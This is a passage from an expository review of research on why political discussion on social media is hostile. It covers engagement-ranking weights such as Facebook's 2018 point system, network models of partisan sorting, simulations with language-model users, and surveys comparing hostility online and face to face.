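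How much engagement hostile posts get also changes with events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* covers posts by partisan accounts around the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, both in July 2024. Out-group hostility was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement for both parties, but expressions of solidarity became significantly more predictive just after a party's own leader came under threat. An engagement ranking would presumably have promoted posts expressing solidarity in those days.

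All these share counts are also hard to interpret because Facebook and Twitter were already ranking posts, so a post may have many shares partly because the platform showed it to many people. Ranking is probably not the whole explanation, since low-quality news gets more engagement than better news from the same user even on platforms without ranking algorithms. But low-quality news differs from partisan attacks, and only an experiment can show that hostile content itself holds people's attention.

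For an experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension that recorded what they saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from a randomly chosen group without telling them, and it did so for six weeks. It hid everything that scored above 0.3 on Detoxify, which was 7% of the posts, comments and replies they would have seen.

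Engagement in that group fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect, on an index that combined time spent, posts, reactions, advertisements seen and several other measures. The drop was larger on Facebook, where people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (9%) and saw 27% fewer advertisements. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing.

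A feed missing 7% of its text might be less engaging even if the missing text wasn't toxic. To check, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people and varied how toxic the posts were. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, even though this took time and earned them nothing. Together the two experiments are good evidence that toxicity increases engagement. They don't show how much of the effect comes from partisan attacks, because Detoxify also flags quarrels about football and swearing between friends.

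These results are compatible with the low like counts that the nine-country study found for posts mentioning an opponent, because the two studies measured different things. Messages *to* opponents often reach people with little reason to like them, whereas Rathje and colleagues studied posts *about* opponents, written for followers who mostly agree. They also counted shares on posts that had mostly been up for a long time, while the nine-country study counted likes in the first few minutes.

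On Facebook, out-group words strongly predicted shares, comments, and "angry" and "haha" reactions. How much a platform favours attacks will therefore depend on how heavily its ranking counts comments and shares compared with likes.

### How weights turn reactions into reach

An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. A politician posts twice in one day. The first post announces that both parties have agreed to repair a road, and the second accuses the other party of letting the roads rot. A typical follower has an 8% chance of liking the road post and a 1% chance of replying to it. For the attack, the chances are 5% and 3%, because it provokes arguments. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of $w$, the scores are:

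$$\text{road post} = 0.08 + 0.01w \qquad\qquad \text{attack} = 0.05 + 0.03w$$

| Weight on a reply | Road post | Attack | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 | Road post |
| 1.5 | 0.095 | 0.095 | Tie |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.20 | Attack |
| 30 | 0.38 | 0.95 | Attack |

At any reply weight above 1.5, the attack ranks first, even though followers are more likely to like the other post. A heavy weight on replies would also lift a request for advice or news of a birth if those drew as many replies.

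The order then affects what the politician learns. Suppose that 900 of the politician's 1,000 followers see whichever post ranks first, and 400 see the other one. The responses would be:

| Weight on a reply | Road post | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 likes, 9 replies | 20 likes, 12 replies |
| 30 | 32 likes, 4 replies | 45 likes, 27 replies |

With the low weight, the road post gets more than three times as many likes as the attack. With the high weight, the attack gets more likes as well as more replies, and the politician may conclude that followers prefer attacks, even though their tastes are the same in both rows.

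Real feeds may respond to individual readers more slowly than the critics' account implies. In the hiding experiment, an extension removed toxic posts before people could see or react to them, so a ranking that adapted quickly should have started choosing milder posts for them. But the posts that the platforms chose for this group, before the extension removed any, were as toxic on average as those they chose for everyone else. Six weeks may have been too short for the rankings to adapt, or the platforms may have relied on people's earlier behaviour, their phone use or the reactions of other users.

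Audits of X and Bluesky test the link more directly by comparing ranked feeds with unranked ones. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) covers a recent audit.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented case of a platform putting heavy weights on comments and reshares is Facebook's change to its News Feed in 2018. During 2017, users had been commenting, liking and resharing less, and managers feared they would eventually stop using the site. In January 2018, Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would give priority to posts that sparked conversations and "meaningful interactions" between people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that the change would be good for users' well-being and that he expected it to reduce the time they spent on the site.

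To measure meaningful interactions, Facebook gave points to different actions. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, takes these values from an internal note of December 2017:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook could then multiply the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group or 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment between strangers was still worth 9 points. A comment needed at least five different "tokens" (roughly, words) to count as significant, so "You people are disgusting liars" would have qualified but "Congratulations!" would not.

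Facebook produced these numbers in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and used experiments to estimate how much each kind encouraged people to post again. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research organization, pointed out that the note did not mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments.

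*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe what followed. The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. But in the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was the BuzzFeed article "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed's videos, self-care articles and animal stories spread poorly.

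Some of Facebook's own researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In November 2018, another Facebook researcher analysed posts that linked to BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers and sites, and found that posts with more negative comments also got more clicks.

Much of the later criticism focused on the emoji reactions. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reported that from 2017 Facebook's ranking algorithm had treated an "angry" reaction as five times as valuable as a like. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook took a reaction as a sign of a stronger emotional response than a like. Reason (2021) objected that "love" had the same weight and that people used it far more often, 11 billion times a week compared with 429 million for "angry".

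This is a good objection to the claim that the formula favoured anger across Facebook as a whole, but people reacted differently to political posts. In the data that Rathje and colleagues collected, "angry" was the most common emoji reaction to posts by liberal news outlets, conservative news outlets and Democrats in Congress. For Republicans in Congress, "love" was slightly more common. Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to 1.5 points and planned to cut it to zero in the autumn of 2020.

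The documents are persuasive because employees wrote them for one another, and much of what they wrote was against the company's interest. But they don't isolate the effect of the ranking. Facebook pointed out that it had already used likes, comments and shares to rank posts before 2018, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Outside events also make the ranking's effect harder to identify. Insults and threats on public Spanish pages about politics and society rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in late 2017, and a constitutional crisis could produce such a rise under any ranking.

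Facebook's later decisions are stronger evidence, because people with access to its private data evidently thought that the weights in the formula mattered. One part of the formula boosted posts likely to gather comments and shares as they passed down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for political and health posts also reduced false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it to other posts, Zuckerberg did not want to go ahead if it reduced engagement. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits. However, the tests that Hagey and Horwitz describe measured false content rather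 than hostility.

### Authors learn what travels

The last step in the argument is that the ranking changes what people post. Political parties told Facebook they had changed their behaviour because of the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

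All these people had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed was losing traffic, and a party that runs a nasty campaign would rather blame an algorithm for it. Still, a party gains little by exaggerating how negative its own posts have become, and the complaints came from several countries with different politics, so they deserve some weight as testimony about why authors changed their tone. The Polish figure is only one team's estimate and is weak evidence about parties in general.

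American politicians praised their own party on Twitter more often than they attacked the other, even though the attacks got about twice as many likes. Among their tweets about the parties between 2016 and 2020, 35% praised their own side and 29% attacked the other, and about two-thirds of their accounts posted more praise than attacks. Politicians were therefore less responsive to likes than the simplest version of the argument implies. They evidently care about more than likes, since they also need to impress donors, reporters, colleagues, and voters who never use Twitter.

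Ordinary users also seem to learn from rewards. In 2021, Brady and three co-authors reported in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* that Twitter users who got more likes and shares for outraged posts were more likely to express outrage later. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, users were less sensitive to this feedback and more inclined to follow the local norm. This fits Zoizner and Levy's finding that toxicity spreads mainly among allies. It also means that reducing these rewards might have the least effect where outrage is most common.

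Exposure can change what people write even if rewards stay the same. In the hiding experiment, the extension left participants' own posts alone, but those posts became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, perhaps partly because people had fewer insults to answer. Sharing may work differently. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), on a large experiment in India, attributes a fall in toxic sharing mainly to people viewing fewer posts, and less to a decline in their tendency to share toxic ones.

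Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, combines these effects in a broader argument. He describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment" where some messages earn rewards, people learn which ones spread, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. He writes about misinformation, but the reasoning applies equally well to hostility.

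Selection could change the supply even if no author learned anything. In an invented example, accounts that mostly attack opponents start with 10% of a platform's political audience. Their audience grows by 5% a month, because ranking gives their posts more reach, while other accounts grow by 2%. After two years, the attackers' share is

$$\frac{10 \times 1.05^{24}}{10 \times 1.05^{24} + 90 \times 1.02^{24}} \approx 18\%$$

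Nobody has become more hostile, but a political post picked at random, weighted by audience size, is almost twice as likely to come from an attacker.

Clementson uses this argument to explain why experiments on individual readers have produced mixed results even though ranking may do serious harm. Such experiments barely change the incentives of people who write posts, so they can't detect ranking's effect on what gets posted. This is a fair point, but it also makes the claim hard to refute. A good test would need a platform to change its ranking weights for whole countries or communities at different times, so that researchers could see whether people there changed what they posted. Clementson's article is a commentary and does not report such a test.

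### Whether engagement shows what people want

A defender of engagement ranking can accept much of this chain and still deny that the ranking is at fault, because people choose what to click on and perhaps like political combat. Facebook's internal evidence gives this view some support. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a 2018 presentation in which an employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal" and wrote that usage dropped immediately wherever Facebook turned it off. The people who went to Reddit when the extension hid toxic posts may also have been looking for something they missed.

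Hiding toxic content can make people feel worse. In a field experiment, it raised an index of anxiety and depression symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations, possibly because people felt lonelier or could no longer compare themselves favourably with others.

But engagement is a poor guide to what people value. Someone may dislike an insulting post and still be unable to resist reading the comments and joining the argument. More such posts would increase that person's engagement while making the experience worse. In their survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested for this by asking participants how much they would need to be paid to read similar posts again. There were signs that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, and they found it less entertaining. They did not want more money to read a post that contained swearing but no hatred, and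 they found it *more* entertaining than a cleaner version. The defence that engagement ranking gives people what they value is therefore stronger for coarse language than for hatred.

People's opinions of their feeds also differ from what they click on. In repeated Facebook surveys during the summer after its 2018 change, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. Rathje and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that posts users rated "bad for the world" got more engagement. When Facebook tested a way to rank those posts lower, engagement fell, and the company did not adopt the change. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues found almost no earlier research on whether ranked feeds give people more of what they say they want than a chronological or random feed would.

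Even when readers enjoy an attack, their clicks don't reflect the interests of the people it targets. A platform might therefore have good reason to show fewer attacks than its most engaged users would choose. The effect on time spent on the platform is less predictable than the hiding experiment suggests. When Stray and colleagues tested alternative rankings designed to be less divisive, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X.

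## The view that the network itself drives the hostility

Some researchers think that following, reposting and replying can divide people into hostile camps even where every feed is chronological, so they doubt that ranking is the main cause of the hostility. People follow accounts they agree with, and their allies' reposts lead them to more accounts of the same kind. The opponents they come across are mostly strangers, and often appear in posts that an ally shared in anger. If this is right, much of the hostility on a platform could remain after it switched off ranking.

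The idea is hard to test directly because nobody can regrow X's network from scratch without an algorithm. Most of the support for it therefore comes from models in which simulated people follow a few rules while researchers vary who meets whom. Like the model of engagement ranking, these models can show only what is possible, and the evidence about real networks is more limited.

### How distant contact can sort people by party

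The best-known version of the argument comes from *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (Törnberg, 2022), which proposes that digital media divide people by bringing them into contact with others far outside their local area. This reverses the usual worry that digital media isolate people in echo chambers.

His model is a network of people who each have a party, which never changes, and opinions on several topics, which start out random. Komuro (2025), in *The impact of digital media-driven affective polarisation on epidemic dynamics*, borrows the model to study disease and writes out its rule. At each step:

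1. The computer picks a person at random and draws up a list of candidates for that person to meet. Some are neighbours, and the rest come from anywhere in the network. The share from anywhere represents the influence of digital media.
2. It scores how similar each candidate is to the person.
3. It picks one candidate, favouring similar ones.
4. The person copies one opinion on which the two differ.

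The similarity score and the chance of picking candidate $j$ are

$$\text{similarity}_j = \frac{c \times \text{same party} + \text{shared opinions}}{c + n} \qquad\qquad P(j) \propto (\text{similarity}_j)^h$$

Here "same party" is 1 or 0, $n$ is the number of topics, $c$ is how much party counts compared with one opinion, and $h$ is the strength of homophily.

Suppose there are five topics and $c$ is 2, as in Komuro's version. A Republican could meet either of two people: a fellow Republican who shares two opinions, with a similarity of 4/7, or a Democrat who shares three, with a similarity of 3/7. If $h$ is 1, the chance of meeting the Democrat is 43%. If $h$ is 4, it falls to 24%. Komuro sets $h$ to 32, which makes the chance about 1 in 10,000. But a Democrat who shared four opinions would be as likely to be chosen as the fellow Republican.

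Nobody in this model dislikes anyone, and every meeting makes one person more like another. The model can still produce a divided society, because the result depends on whom people copy. When all contact is local, neighbours copy one another until many of them share most opinions, whatever their party. In a University of Amsterdam release about the paper, Törnberg gives the example of a Mississippi Republican who has more in common with a Mississippi Democrat than with a Texas Republican. Distant strangers haven't influenced one another in this way, so whether they seem similar depends more on party. As people copy distant members of their own party, small chance differences between the parties grow, and opinions on one topic after another line up with party.

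To measure the result, Törnberg takes the average agreement between members of the same party and subtracts the average agreement between members of different parties. In an invented example, two towns are the same size, and each is half Republican and half Democratic. Everyone agrees with their own town on every topic and disagrees with the other town on every topic. Two Republicans picked at random agree half the time, and so do a Republican and a Democrat, so the measure is 0. If people instead always agreed with members of their own party and never with members of the other, the measure would be 1. Two people picked at random would still have a 50% chance of agreeing, but neighbours from different parties would now disagree on every topic.

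Contact with distant strangers leads people to sort themselves by party only if homophily, the tendency to be drawn to similar others, is above a certain threshold. Below that threshold, no amount of distant contact would have this effect.

The model also does not simulate hostility, since it contains opinions but no feelings or messages. Törnberg relies on other research for the idea that this kind of sorting underlies dislike between parties. The idea is plausible, because people have more reason to stay civil with an opponent who is an ally on another issue, but his argument assumes it and the simulation does not test it. In the University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022), Törnberg compares social media to the island in *Lord of the Flies*, where separate groups form and come into conflict, but his model does not include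 the conflict.

An earlier model suggests that such a division could be hard to undo. In *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society*, Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues (2021) found two stable states: weak identities with mixed connections, and strong identities with uniform groups. Once the simulated society had split, reversing the change that caused the split did not readily reunite it.

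### A minimal platform with simulated users

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) replaced these simple rules with language models. They created 500 simulated users with ages, incomes, religions, interests and party loyalties drawn from the American National Election Studies, and had GPT-4o-mini decide what each would do. The users started with no connections. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about one of ten news headlines, repost something, or follow someone.

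The users soon separated by party. The researchers measured this with the E–I index, the number of links between the parties minus the number within them, divided by the total. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, so only about 8% of follows crossed party lines. Attention was also very unequal. The top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. Users with stronger party loyalties had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

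Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, each in a more extreme form than a company would be likely to adopt:

| Change | Separation by party | Inequality of attention | Extra influence of strong partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in chronological order | No improvement | Fell sharply | Rose |
| Favour posts with few reposts | No change | Fell | No change |
| Favour posts by opponents | Little change | Little change | Little change |
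| Favour posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | Fell slightly | Rose slightly | Fell substantially |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide users' biographies | Little change | Rose slightly | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg call the fourth change a bridging algorithm, though it scored the wording of posts and did not check whether people on both sides valued them. It raised the share of follows that crossed party lines from about 8% to 13%. This was the largest reduction in separation, but one of the five runs of the unchanged platform also reached 13%, and in that run strong partisans had almost no extra influence. With only five runs of each version, some of the benefit could be due to chance.

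The researchers conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their basic platform is weak evidence for this, because half of every user's feed was popular posts by strangers, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. The chronological version is a better test because it removed that ranking, and users still separated by party just as much. If simulated users resemble real ones in this respect, a chronological feed would make attention more equal but would not bring the two sides together.

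A platform with separate camps is not necessarily hostile, though. The study's results concern who follows whom and whose posts spread. It did not measure the tone of the posts, and the simulated users could not reply to each other.

### Mixing people who already dislike each other

If people already dislike the other side, mixing the two groups may push them further apart. Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman (2025), in *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*, model a society of two parties, red and blue, in which everyone faces the same choice, such as whether to wear a mask. People want to do what their allies do and the opposite of what their opponents do. Each person adds up

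$$\text{pull} = \alpha\,(\text{in}_1 - \text{in}_0) - \beta\,(\text{out}_1 - \text{out}_0)$$

The term $\text{in}_1$ is the share of the person's contacts who are allies wearing masks, $\text{in}_0$ is the share who are allies not wearing them, and the "out" terms are the corresponding shares for opponents. The strength of in-group love is $\alpha$, and the strength of out-group hate is $\beta$. In the simplest version, a person wears a mask if the pull is positive and stops if it is negative.

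Nettasinghe and colleagues give a case in which $\alpha$ is 0.8, $\beta$ is 0.7 and 65% of people are red. Suppose that 80% of each party wear masks at first. If people mix without regard to party, 35% of a blue person's contacts are blue. Allies who wear masks outnumber allies who don't by 0.28 − 0.07, or 0.21 of all contacts. For opponents, the difference is 0.52 − 0.13, or 0.39. The pull is 0.8 × 0.21 − 0.7 × 0.39, which is about −0.11, so the blue person stops wearing a mask. The table compares this network with one in which each person is more likely to be connected to members of their own party:

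| Network | Person | Contacts who are allies | Effect of allies | Effect of opponents | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Red | 65% | +0.31 | −0.15 | Mask |
| Mixed | Blue | 35% | +0.17 | −0.27 | No mask |
| Partly separated | Red | 81% | +0.39 | −0.08 | Mask |
| Partly separated | Blue | 56% | +0.27 | −0.19 | Mask |

In the mixed network, blue people see masks mostly on red people and start to give up their own. This gives red people another reason to keep wearing theirs, and eventually every red person wears a mask and no blue person does. In the partly separated network, everyone ends up wearing a mask. People's levels of love and hate are the same in both networks.

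In a fully mixed society, the outcome also depends on whether out-group hate is stronger than in-group love. If hate is stronger, agreement is impossible, and some party-line split or even division follows, whatever the sizes of the groups. If love is stronger, agreement is possible but not certain, as the example shows.

These results are a warning to designers who want to break up echo chambers, but they don't explain where the hostility comes from. The researchers choose $\beta$ at the start and keep it constant, so the model describes how existing animosity affects people's choices in different networks. Its possible outcomes are also unrealistically neat. *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* (2024) points out that either everyone agrees, the parties split completely, or each party divides exactly in half.

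Nettasinghe and colleagues ran the model on real networks of friends from Facebook and Brightkite, and the results closely matched their equations. But they assigned people to parties at random and had them follow the model's rule. The match therefore shows that the equations approximate the simulation well, but it doesn't test whether Facebook's users behave this way.

### Small worlds and hubs

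In real social networks, unlike in a simple mix of red and blue, a short chain of acquaintances usually connects any two people, and a few people have far more connections than everyone else. Serracín Morales and Nettasinghe (2026) applied the same rule to networks with each of these features in *Affective Polarization on Small-World and Scale-Free Networks*.

For the first, they placed people in a ring, with each person connected only to those nearby, and then replaced a share $p$ of the links with links to random people. Even a few such shortcuts make the whole network much easier to cross. If both parties start with the same majority preference, everyone ends up agreeing when

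$$p < \frac{\alpha}{(\alpha + \beta) \times m}$$

where $m$ is the larger party's share of the population. With the numbers from the mask example, the limit is 0.8/(1.5 × 0.65), or about 0.82. The society can replace up to 82% of its local links with random ones before the blue minority breaks away.

Serracín Morales and Nettasinghe conclude that "smaller worlds", where shorter chains of links connect people, can amplify divisions. However, they put all the red people on one part of the ring and all the blue people on the other, so almost every local link joined allies. Random links therefore shortened the chains and also connected people to opponents. The contact with opponents seems to explain the whole result, because the researchers note that if the two parties are scattered around the ring, the outcome is the same as if every link were random, so the length of the chains makes no difference.

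The ring model therefore also differs from Törnberg's in its explanation of why distant contact divides people. In Törnberg's model, neighbourhoods contain both parties and distant contact lets people find allies to copy, whereas in the ring, neighbourhoods contain one party and distant contact exposes people to opponents they react against. If Törnberg is right, platforms should encourage contact between local people of different parties, but in the ring model any contact with opponents adds to the division.

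Serracín Morales and Nettasinghe found that, in networks with highly connected people, agreement is certain if even the person with the fewest friends and most enemies feels a stronger pull from the friends. Highly connected people make this condition hard to meet. In one case, in-group love was 150 times as strong as out-group hate. When nobody could have more than 100 friends or 100 enemies, everyone agreed. When the limit was 1,000, some people with very few friends and hundreds of enemies chose the opposite of what everyone else did. Unanimity is a very strict standard, and a society in which nearly everyone agrees is hardly polarized. Still, the result suggests that the effects of out-group contact may be concentrated in a few people who face very large numbers of opponents, as politicians do on X.

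### Quotes and public replies

Networks also affect hostility through the tools people use to communicate. A public reply lets the writer's allies watch, and a quote post goes further by showing the opponent's words to the quoter's own followers, usually with a comment.

In a hypothetical example, a woman with 200 followers complains about a new school rule. A fifth of her followers see the post, and only two of those 40 readers are political opponents. Then an opponent with 50,000 followers quotes it with a mocking comment. If a fifth of those followers see the quote, her complaint gains 10,000 readers, nearly all from the other side. If one in 200 of them replies to her, she receives 50 replies from opponents. The quote has raised the share of her exchanges that are with opponents, though none of these people has become more hostile and no ranking algorithm has to be involved.

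Quotes also give a distorted picture of the other side, since people who want to mock their opponents have reason to pick the worst posts they can find. A model by Nettasinghe and colleagues suggests how a false impression of the other side could become true. In their hypothetical example, liberals and conservatives drink lattes equally often at first, but conservatives mostly see liberals doing it. Some conservatives then give up lattes, which leads liberals to embrace them.

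This account fits the earlier survey finding that people express more animosity in front of someone from their own party. But the evidence that the quote button itself causes hostility is indirect. The nine-country study of Twitter combined quotes with replies and other mentions, so it can't show whether quotes are worse. X's algorithm also ranks posts higher if they are likely to attract quotes, which makes it hard to separate the button's effect from the algorithm's. A platform could test this by removing the button for a random group of large accounts and counting the hostile replies that reach the people they would otherwise have quoted.

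### Does contact with opponents cool or inflame?

If the models are right, contact with distant opponents should often polarize people further. Two field experiments gave results that seem to conflict. In 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow an automated account that reposted political messages from the other side. Republicans held more conservative views afterwards. In 2021, Ro'ee Levy reported an experiment that offered Facebook users subscriptions to news outlets from the other side. Seeing that news reduced their affective polarization.

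*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, which covers both results, points out that the Facebook experiment showed people news outlets rather than opinion leaders. A news report about an opponent's policy may be less provoking than a politician's attack on one's own side. The experiments also differed in what they measured, since Bail and colleagues asked about policies, while Levy's result concerns feelings towards the other party. A person could become more conservative without disliking Democrats more, so the Twitter experiment is weaker evidence about hostility than its fame suggests.

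The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2023) sees some support for Törnberg's mechanism in the Twitter result. That support is loose at best, because people in his model sort themselves by copying distant allies, while the Twitter users were reading opponents. Neither experiment rearranged a whole network or had opponents talk to each other.

Offline contact between partisans looks more encouraging. Baldassarri and de Jong (2025), in *Partisanship Meets Social Networks*, surveyed Americans during the 2022 congressional elections about their close relationships and their acquaintances, meaning people they knew by name and would stop to talk to in the street. On average, about a third of the acquaintances whose party they reported belonged to the other party. Even among people with no close relationships across party lines, the share was 26%, and only 5% of respondents had no acquaintances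 from the other party.

People with many acquaintances from the other party felt warmer towards it, by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Having a close relationship with at least one opponent was associated with a difference of 0.06. Both figures are adjusted for age, education, ideology, strength of partisanship and other factors.

The researchers also tested whether people would act on these feelings when it could cost them money. Each respondent chose either an engineer or a supermarket worker as a partner for a logic puzzle, and earned a bonus if they and their partner both solved it. Most people chose the engineer when both candidates belonged to their own party. When the engineer belonged to the other party, people with few out-party acquaintances were 37 percentage points less likely to choose him, compared with 23 points for people with many.

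Friendlier people may make more friends across party lines, and Baldassarri and de Jong can't rule this out. They therefore ran an experiment in which half the respondents first thought about how similar their Republican and Democratic acquaintances were in income, interest in politics and love of country. The exercise produced a small but statistically significant fall in animosity. This result supports the idea that knowing ordinary opponents corrects exaggerated beliefs about them, though the experiment tested reminding people of acquaintances they already had, not giving them new ones.

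Online networks may sometimes provide this kind of contact. Baldassarri and de Jong describe an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which people who stopped using Facebook came to think less well of other ethnic groups. This is probably because their online networks were more diverse than their offline ones, so leaving Facebook meant spending more time with their own group.

The type of contact therefore seems to matter more than the amount. Acquaintances are often neighbours and colleagues, who meet repeatedly and have more to talk about than politics. Most opponents on X are strangers who met through a political post. The models omit this difference. In Nettasinghe and colleagues' model, every opponent has the same repelling effect, whether a senator or a neighbour.

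### How far to trust the models

Critics can object that researchers built these models to polarize. *Attraction by pairwise coherence explains the emergence of ideological sorting* lists several ways to get that result, including models in which people ignore views too far from their own and models in which disagreement drives people apart. Since so many rules lead to polarization, producing it is little reason to believe a model's rules. Some models also include the division from the start. In *Co-evolution of groups and opinions in an agent-based model*, the main factor behind polarized outcomes is whether people take account of an out-group at all. In a model described in PsyPost's *The hidden cost of increased social connectivity*, people with opposing stances automatically become enemies.

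Törnberg's model can be defended well against part of this objection. As the Emerging Scholars Network explains, it includes neither echo chambers nor a "backfire effect" in which people reject whatever their opponents believe. The same rules produce little polarization when contact is local, so the division comes from changing who meets whom. But the model assumes fixed parties and a strong preference for similar people, so it is best read as a claim about what distant contact does in a society where party already matters a great deal.

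Another problem is that a language model told to act as a Republican may imitate the portrayals of Republicans in its training data, which could be more partisan than real Republicans are. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, cite evidence that simulated users vary less than people do, and recommend using simulations to choose which ideas to test later on humans. Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with two other language models and got the same patterns, so the patterns are probably not a quirk of GPT-4o-mini, but all three models could have learned the same stereotypes.

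Comparisons with human experiments are mixed. When Li and colleagues added news posts to simulated feeds, engagement with news rose, as attention to news had in a similar human study. The increases were also similar in size once the team adjusted for how much news each study added. But paying attention to news is a much simpler reaction than hostility.

In *A Natural Language Agentic Approach to Study Affective Polarization*, Malvicini, Gajewska and colleagues (2026) had 77 pairs of simulated Republicans and Democrats chat, once about immigration and once about the meaning of life. Democrats warmed to Republicans by about 6 degrees on a feeling thermometer, and Republicans warmed to Democrats by about 1, so simulated partisans do not always become more hostile when they meet. However, the results were almost the same for both topics, which suggests that the content of the conversations may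 not have mattered much. In the human experiment that inspired the simulation, cross-party conversation reduced affective polarization among Republicans as well as Democrats.

Separation and hostility occur together in real networks, as in the nine countries on Twitter, but those data can't show that one causes the other. Separation also can't fully explain who is hostile. Serracín Morales and Nettasinghe describe a study of Twitter discussions about climate change in which deniers were more hostile to the other camp than believers were, even though the two camps were separated from each other.

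Supporters of the network view can reasonably reply that separation and hostility probably feed each other, so neither has to come first. If so, changing people's connections should change how they treat one another. Platforms already suggest accounts to follow, so one of them could test this by suggesting local people from both parties to users in some randomly chosen cities, and the usual accounts to users in others. Researchers could then see whether hostile replies and feelings towards opponents changed over the following year.

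## The view that people and politics bring the hostility with them

Other researchers think that feeds and networks mostly reveal hostility that forms elsewhere. In their view, some people are aggressive wherever they discuss politics, and such people are disproportionately drawn to it. Elections, killings and court rulings also anger people who are usually calmer. Platforms are easy to blame for this hostility because they put it in writing where millions can read it.

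Researchers can test this view more directly than the network view, because they can compare the same people or the same kind of conversation in different settings.

### The same people online and face to face

Most people find political discussion less pleasant online. In *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, Bor and Petersen (2021) asked Americans and Danes to rate the tone of political discussions online and face to face, with higher numbers being more positive. Americans rated face-to-face discussions 0.49 on average and online discussions 0.35. Danes rated them 0.60 and 0.36.

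A popular explanation is that human psychology suits face-to-face conversation, so people lose their restraint when they can't see the person they are talking to. Bor and Petersen call this the mismatch hypothesis and tested it in eight studies with 8,434 people. In four surveys, people reported how often they did hostile things in political discussions, such as making comments that others could take as a threat. They answered separately for online and face-to-face discussions. On a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (several times a day), Bor and Petersen found:

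| Survey | People | Average hostility offline | Average hostility online | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,515 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| Denmark | 1,041 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| United States | 998 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| United States | 770 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.84 |

The people who were hostile online were mostly the same people who were hostile offline, and they were hostile about as often in both places. Someone who was never hostile offline had a predicted online hostility score of no more than 0.03. Hostile people also tended to say they would take large risks for money, power or fame. In the three surveys that measured this trait, its correlation with online hostility was between 0.41 and 0.53.

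Online discussion may seem nastier because more people witness each attack. Hundreds may read an argument on Facebook that only a few people would overhear in a café. Danes scored 0.38 for how often they saw someone insult a stranger online, compared with 0.17 offline. For insults aimed at themselves, the scores were much closer, at 0.15 and 0.11. Americans showed the same pattern, but the differences were small. They scored 0.34 online and 0.28 offline for insults aimed at strangers, and 0.22 and 0.20 for insults aimed at themselves.

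One weakness is that people were describing their own behaviour. Someone who admits to insults in one setting will probably admit to them in the other, which raises the correlation. Two of the surveys also found that people talked about politics less online than offline. If they were hostile as often online as offline, but in fewer conversations, their online conversations were more hostile on average. This second objection applies less to the last survey in the table, where people talked about politics about equally often in both settings.

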